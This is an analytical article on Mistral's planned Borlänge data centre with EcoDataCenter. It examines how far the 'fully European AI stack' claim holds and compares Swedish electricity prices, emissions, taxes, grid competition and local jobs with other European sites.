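Mistral and EcoDataCenter promised a "fully European AI stack" when they announced the project. The claim holds for some layers but not for others.

| Layer | Who provides it | Is it European? |
|---|---|---|
| Land | EcoDataCenter, which bought it from Borlänge municipality | Yes |
| Building | ByggPartner and Bravida | Yes, as far as the main announced contracts show |
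| Operator | EcoDataCenter, owned by Areim's fund | Yes, but the fund also has international investors |
| Chips | Nvidia | No, American |
| Cloud service | Mistral Compute | Yes, with some exceptions for data |
| Models | Mistral, plus open models from other developers | Mostly |
| Mistral's investors | ASML, Bpifrance, Samsung, Nvidia, Microsoft and others | Mixed |
| Mistral's customers | Mainly European companies and governments, plus Microsoft and others | Mixed |

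Under Mistral's terms, customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe, but "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside Europe may still occur. These terms cover Mistral's current service, and the company may offer stricter ones at Borlänge.

Some of the models also come from outside Europe. In August 2026 Mistral announced that its platform would run open models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral runs the model on its own infrastructure, so using it doesn't involve sending data to China. However, "fully European" describes Mistral's own models, not every model a customer can choose.

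Mistral's investors also come from several continents. South Korea's Samsung led the €3 billion round in September 2026 with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. Earlier investors include the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Foreign shareholders don't necessarily have any say over who can use a data centre, so they are a smaller problem for the claim than the chips are.

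**The case for the claim** is mainly that no American cloud provider can cut off a customer if one European company runs the building and another runs the computers and the cloud service. Losing access became a more practical concern in June 2026, when a US decision paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. A decision like that wouldn't affect a European company using one of Mistral's open models at Borlänge. Local processing also helps customers who must keep their data in Europe.

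Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, made a stronger version of this argument when his institution signed up for compute units: "Innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe." Borlänge falls short of that standard because it uses Nvidia's chips.

**The first argument against the claim** is that the supplier of critical chips remains American, as La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) stressed. Dastin called separating Europe from US technology "a tall order". If the US government restricted exports, the GPUs already in Borlänge would keep working, but Mistral would struggle to expand the site or replace failed parts. Customers will also expect Mistral to buy a new generation of chips every few years, which would renew the dependence.

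The other objection is to Mistral's agreement with Microsoft, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, described as "reviving old sovereignty questions". In February Mensch had argued that countries gain little from building data centres only for American cloud giants, and five months later he agreed to rent capacity to one of them. The two are compatible, because Microsoft is taking only part of the capacity and its money helps pay for more. But until Mistral has built more, every GPU Microsoft uses is one fewer for European customers to rent directly.

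Smith answered that the partnership combines American and European technology in a way that provides "continuous and assured access". This is partly convincing, because Azure customers would be using computers that a French company controls, but they would still reach them through an American company's cloud service. If Microsoft had to suspend a customer's account, the location of the GPUs wouldn't help the customer much.

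Some of Mistral's own services also run on American companies' servers, as The Decoder noted in February. Borlänge could reduce that dependence by giving Mistral somewhere else to run them. "European-run" would describe the project more accurately than "fully European". Customers who want protection from an American cut-off would get most of it by buying directly from Mistral, and less by buying through Azure.

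## Why Sweden?

Arthur Mensch said Mistral chose Sweden because its electricity is low-carbon and fairly cheap, and because Mistral wants to spread its capacity across Europe. But France's electricity is nearly as clean, and the price difference is tiny next to the €1.2 billion investment. It probably mattered more that EcoDataCenter had a site that could open in 2027, because such sites are scarce in Europe. This is an inference that Mistral hasn't confirmed.

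### Stated and inferred reasons

Mensch gave the environmental reason at Techarena, where he said that Mistral works with many European companies and that "sustainability is a big concern for us", Tech.eu reported. Many large companies count their suppliers' emissions as well as their own, so a customer that rents computing from Mistral has reason to care where the electricity comes from.

The other two reasons come from his Financial Times interview. The Decoder summarised him as calling Swedish energy "relatively cheap", and PYMNTS quoted his remark about spreading capacity. Of the three reasons, only spreading capacity rules out another site in France, but it would apply equally to Spain or Finland.

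Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, gave political stability as another reason at the same conference. She said Sweden's position on AI was "not going to change tomorrow in a new tweet", an apparent criticism of Donald Trump. She was comparing Europe with the United States, so this doesn't explain why a French company would prefer Sweden to France.

Commentators usually also cite the cold climate and business-friendly rules. The law firm CMS lists both in *Navigating the future of data centres in Sweden I*, along with a competitive corporate tax rate and no restrictions on foreign ownership. The Nordic Investment Bank (NIB, 2024) wrote that AI had made the Nordics a preferred region for data centres. CMS advises investors in Swedish data centres and NIB lends to EcoDataCenter, so both have an interest in the region's success. The climate matters less for Mistral than for most tenants,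 because outside air could cool Vera Rubin's warm-water system for most of the year near Paris too.

### Is Swedish electricity cleaner than French?

Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* puts the carbon intensity of the electricity Sweden consumed in 2025 at 21.3 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and that of the electricity it produced at 19.0 grams. French production was below 20 grams, according to Enerdata's summary of the French grid operator's annual figures. Finland's grid operator, Fingrid (2026), reported 26 grams.

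The French and Swedish figures probably don't measure the same thing. Sweden burned almost no fossil fuel for electricity, so most of its 19 grams must come from building power stations and producing their fuel. France's total of 10.9 million tonnes looks like emissions from burning fuel alone. If both figures covered only those emissions, Sweden's would be somewhat lower. But even a gap of 20 grams would cut emissions from Mistral's computers by only about 4,000 tonnes a year.

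In Germany, by contrast, lignite, a soft brown coal, supplied 15 per cent of electricity generation in 2025, according to figures in *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026) from SMARD, the German regulator's market data service. Lignite emits roughly a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so it alone adds about 150 grams to the German average. At that level, Mistral's computers would cause at least 30,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

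Norway's electricity is also very clean. Nearly 90 per cent of it comes from hydropower, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's monthly market report, *Nuläget på elmarknaden* (2026). Low-carbon electricity can therefore help explain why Mistral chose Sweden over Germany, but not why it looked outside France or preferred Sweden to Norway.

Some customers may want renewable power, which would favour Sweden over France. Renewables supplied 72 per cent of the electricity Sweden consumed in 2025, while France's supply is largely nuclear. But Borlänge is in SE3, the bidding zone with all of Sweden's nuclear plants. They produced 60 per cent of the zone's electricity in 2025, according to figures in *Energiåret 2025* (2026) from the Swedish energy industry association, Energiföretagen. Mensch used the term "low-carbon", which includes nuclear.

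### How much does the price save?

The day-ahead price, set at auction for the next day's electricity, is the fairest starting point for comparing countries. In France it averaged €61.1 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to *Spot electricity prices remained relatively stable in 2025* by RTE, the French grid operator. Only Norway, Finland and Sweden had lower prices in RTE's European comparison.

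The price at Borlänge, which is in zone SE3, is an estimate because SMARD's table covers only one Swedish zone, SE4 in the far south, at €60.43. Swedish retail contracts that follow the day-ahead price were about 22 per cent cheaper in SE3 than in SE4 in 2025, which suggests an average of about €47 in SE3. The same method gives about €17 in the two northern zones. The SE3 estimate fits Electricity Maps' national average of €43.4, since most Swedish consumption is in the south.

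If Mistral's 23 MW of capacity ran at full power all year, it would use 201,480 megawatt-hours. At €47 per megawatt-hour, that would cost €9.5 million, compared with €12.3 million in France. The table gives the same calculation for other places, using the Finnish price from euenergy.live's *Electricity prices in Finland 2025* and the German and Norwegian prices from SMARD.

| Place | Average price in 2025, per MWh | Yearly bill for 23 MW | Compared with Borlänge |
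|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sweden (SE1 and SE2) | About €17 | €3.4 million | €6.0 million less |
| Finland | €40.70 | €8.2 million | €1.3 million less |
| Borlänge (SE3) | About €47 | €9.5 million | – |
| France | €61.07 | €12.3 million | €2.8 million more |
| Southern Norway (NO2) | €65.40 | €13.2 million | €3.7 million more |
| Germany | €89.32 | €18.0 million | €8.5 million more |

Over five years, Borlänge would save about €14 million compared with France, or 1.2 per cent of the €1.2 billion investment. Cooling would raise the saving a little. If the SE3 average was €45 or €50, the saving would be €3.2 million or €2.2 million a year, which is still small relative to the investment. Even compared with Germany, the saving would be only about 3.5 per cent of the investment.

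By the time of the announcement, traders also expected the gap with France to narrow. RTE reports that French contracts for delivery the following year fell below €50 at the end of 2025. The equivalent Nordic contract was at €38, according to Fortum. That contract follows the Nordic system price, which ignores bottlenecks between zones. The SE3 price was about €7 above the system price in 2025. If that difference continued, electricity in Borlänge would cost about €45, saving at most about €1 million a year compared with France.

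These are wholesale prices, and a large user also pays grid fees and taxes. In Germany, large industrial users paid an average of €144 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to the German energy industry association BDEW (2026), while the wholesale price was €89. A full comparison of Borlänge and France would need the grid fees and contract prices for both sites, which are not public.

### Are Swedish prices less than half the European average?

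EcoDataCenter's *Sweden — where compute investments thrive* advertises Swedish electricity prices of "less than half of the European average". The page gives no source or year, and doesn't specify whether these are wholesale prices or what customers pay.

On 2025 wholesale prices, the claim is close for Sweden as a whole but wrong for Borlänge. The average among Germany's neighbours was €83.78, according to SMARD, and half of that is about €42. Sweden's national average was slightly higher, at €43.4. The estimate for SE3, the price zone that includes Borlänge, is 56 per cent of the neighbours' average. Only the northern zones were clearly below half.

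Germany's neighbours are an imperfect substitute for Europe because they exclude Italy, where the price averaged €115.94 according to AleaSoft, and cheaper countries such as Finland and Spain. A different European average could therefore make the claim true for Sweden as a whole. For the claim to be true for Borlänge, that average would have to exceed €94, and even Britain's average was only about that high in 2025.

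The Swedish Energy Agency's *En samlad analys och bedömning av energiomställningen* describes Swedish electricity prices over a four-year period as among the lowest in the EU, with significant differences between zones.

### A site that was nearly ready

In March 2026, developers were planning or building more than 50 data centres in the Nordic countries, including the one in Borlänge, according to Kritik Bakış's *The Data Centers Have Arrived at the Edge of the Arctic Circle* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article. The article attributed part of the boom to "an acute shortage" of European sites with enough space and power for AI. Kevin Restivo, who leads data centre research at the property firm CBRE, said power was increasingly scarce. Jouni Salonen of Business Finland, a government agency, said developers now mainly wanted quick access to power.

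Cloud companies used to prefer cities such as Frankfurt, London and Paris, partly because some customers, like financial traders, need the shortest possible delays. AI companies can build further away, since a few extra milliseconds hardly matter when a chatbot takes seconds to write its answer. This made places like Borlänge an option just as those cities were running out of space for data centres.

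When Mistral announced its investment, EcoDataCenter already had a permit, a power supply and construction under way. If the first halls are ready in mid-2027, EcoDataCenter will have taken almost three years from buying the land to finishing them. At that pace, a company starting in February 2026 would finish around the end of 2028, so leasing could save Mistral about a year and a half.

That time is worth far more than the cheaper electricity. Mensch forecasts €2 billion in revenue over five years, or about €1.1 million a day, so the yearly saving on electricity compared with France equals less than three days' revenue. A delay would only postpone revenue, but Mistral would also have to wait for computing it needs for its own models, or install GPUs closer to being out of date.

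Mistral may still have had a French alternative despite the shortage. RTE expects France's surplus of low-carbon generation to last for several years, and Mistral is adding sites there. But a national surplus doesn't guarantee a large grid connection at a particular place, and building one can take years. Mistral may also have wanted sites in both countries because neither alone could supply capacity quickly enough.

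Mistral's 23 MW share is also small for an AI site, and the company could probably have found that much power in many places. The power shortage better explains the choice of Sweden if Mistral wanted room to grow. The EcoDataCenter release emphasises the site's "significant scalability", but Mistral has not announced an option to expand.

### Why not further north?

At 2025 electricity prices, Mistral would have saved about €6 million a year by going to northern Sweden instead of Borlänge, more than twice what it saves by choosing Borlänge over France. If cheap electricity had been its main aim, the north would have been the obvious choice.

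Other companies have also chosen Sweden for data centres. Facebook chose Luleå, on the northern coast, for its first data centre outside the United States, partly because of the cold, according to Physics Today's *Facebook builds its first international data center in Sweden* (2011). The operator atNorth is planning a 300 MW site on 50 hectares in northern Sweden, according to its *SWE04 Sollefteå mega site*.

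Amazon, which has three data centres in Sweden, values being close to customers more than natural cooling and cheaper electricity, according to *Trots kyla och billig el i norr* (2026), Cedar News' summary of a report by the Swedish broadcaster SVT. This reason is weaker for Mistral, because building in Luleå, in northern Sweden, instead of Borlänge would add only about 7 milliseconds to a round trip. The two cities are about 660 km apart, and a signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km per millisecond. The delay would be a little longer if the cables take detours.

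Mistral's choice of EcoDataCenter as operator better explains why the data centre is in Borlänge. EcoDataCenter has sold its Piteå site and seems to have dropped Östersund, both in the cheaper northern zones, and its staff and builders are already in Falun, close to Borlänge.

The northern discount is also unreliable. In the third week of March 2026, electricity averaged €13.2 in SE1 and €62.7 in SE3, according to *Läget på elmarknaden vecka 12 2026* (2026) by Energimarknadsinspektionen, the Swedish energy regulator. Five weeks earlier, during a cold spell, SE1 had averaged €129.6, almost as much as SE3. A tenant signing for several years can't assume the north will always be as cheap as in 2025.

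### The end of the tax cut

Sweden's electricity tax is the main weakness in the argument that power there is cheap. In 2017 the country introduced a much lower rate for data centres, which attracted investors. Vattenfall, the state-owned energy company, listed lower tax among the main reasons Canaan, a Chinese maker of blockchain equipment, chose Boden in northern Sweden for a data centre of about 10 MW.

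The government ended the reduced electricity tax rate for data centres in July 2023, so they now pay the ordinary rate, about 0.36 kronor per kilowatt-hour in 2026. The tax on the electricity for Mistral's computers comes to about €6.5 million a year, more than twice the wholesale saving compared with France. France also taxes electricity, but data centres there can qualify for a reduced rate. Borlänge could well be more expensive than France once tax is included.

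The tax change also weakens Busch's argument about stability. Sweden's general policy on AI may be steady, but the country withdrew a tax benefit for data centres after six and a half years, less time than many operators expect to use a building. However, Mistral and EcoDataCenter made their deal after the change, so their calculations should already include the ordinary rate. Five years of tax would cost about €33 million, less than 3 per cent of the announced investment.

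### Price swings

Electricity prices in SE3 vary a lot. The monthly average reached €246 per MWh in December 2022, during the European energy crisis, compared with €47 in December 2025. Electricity for 23 MW would cost €4.2 million for the month at the 2022 price, compared with about €800,000 at the 2025 price.

Electricity was also much more expensive than in 2025 for long periods of 2026, the year of Mistral's announcement. The SE3 price averaged €132.6 in the week that Mensch spoke in Stockholm (Energimarknadsinspektionen, *Läget på elmarknaden vecka 7 2026*). In mid-May, when only 49 per cent of Sweden's nuclear capacity was available, it was still €86.0 (Energimarknadsinspektionen, *Läget på elmarknaden vecka 20 2026*). By then, the war in the Middle East had pushed up European energy prices, according to the *Rapport de surveillance 2025* by CRE, the French energy regulator. The averages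 for 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what Mistral will pay from 2027.

France's monthly average price also varied widely in 2025, from €19.4 to €122.7. A long-term contract can fix much of the price in either country, as EcoDataCenter's hydropower deal may do for part of its consumption at Falun. Mistral could also afford a year of high prices. If the price stayed at €132.6 for twelve months, the bill would be about €27 million, or 7 per cent of the €400 million a year that Mensch expects from the site.

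### Competition for the grid

Restivo says some large data centre operators reserve sites and power long before they need them, partly to keep competitors from getting them. Swedish grid companies have traditionally handled requests in the order they arrive, so a large early reservation can delay a factory or housing project that applies later.

EcoDataCenter plans to rent out its spare power at Borlänge, but until it does, the effect on other applicants could be similar to leaving that power idle. *Data-center infrastructure and energy gentrification* (Libertson, Velkova and Palm, 2021) compares this kind of competition in Sweden to gentrification, in which wealthy newcomers push out existing residents.

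Tor Björn Minde of the research institute RISE has argued that the data centre sector is too small to be a serious problem. He cited an estimate that Swedish data centres used 2.4 TWh in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the country's total energy use, and called them "a drop in the bucket". That total includes petrol and heating fuel. Data centres used nearly 2 per cent of Sweden's electricity that year, and a 600 MW campus at Borlänge running at full power would use more than twice as much as the whole sector did then. National totals also don't show whether a particular town has enough grid capacity.

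The campus is replacing another heavy user of electricity, the Kvarnsveden paper mill. Kvarnsveden was one of several mills that closed between 2000 and 2024, when the Swedish pulp and paper industry's annual electricity use fell from 23.6 TWh to 17.0 TWh. Sweden also produced about 34 TWh more electricity than it used in 2025, roughly 170 times what Mistral's computers need. Competition is therefore mainly for grid connections and power lines rather than for electricity itself. Mistral avoids most of the queue for a connection by renting from a company that already has one.

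### Will it bring jobs?

Nordic municipalities are "very anxious for investment", Salonen told WIRED, and hope that data centres can replace declining industries such as paper and mining. Jobs are especially important to a Swedish municipality because its main income is a tax on residents' earnings.

A data centre needs far fewer people than a paper mill. The February release gives no job figure, but EcoDataCenter expects 125 to 150 permanent jobs at its planned campus in Smedjebacken, which has 150 MW available. At that ratio, Mistral's 23 MW would support about 20 jobs, and a 250 MW campus would support 210 to 250. The Kvarnsveden mill employed about 440 people when Stora Enso decided to close it.

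However, the mill had already closed and Northvolt's battery factory never opened, so the site might otherwise have stayed empty. Construction is also bringing several years of temporary work. The project looks worthwhile for the town, but it won't replace the mill as an employer unless the campus grows close to its largest advertised size.

### Did Mistral consider other countries?

Mistral hasn't named any rival sites in the release or in Mensch's reported remarks, so it is unknown what alternatives it compared, whether it had offers from Norway or Finland, or whether a French site could have opened by 2027. It may not have compared countries systematically. EcoDataCenter could simply have offered suitable halls at the right time.

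Scaleway, a French cloud company that also works with Mistral, has since chosen Sweden for its first supercomputer outside France, according to Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden* (2026). The supercomputer will use AMD's chips rather than Nvidia's. Scaleway's decision suggests that Sweden's appeal to French AI companies goes beyond one deal with EcoDataCenter, though Scaleway may also have followed Mistral's example.
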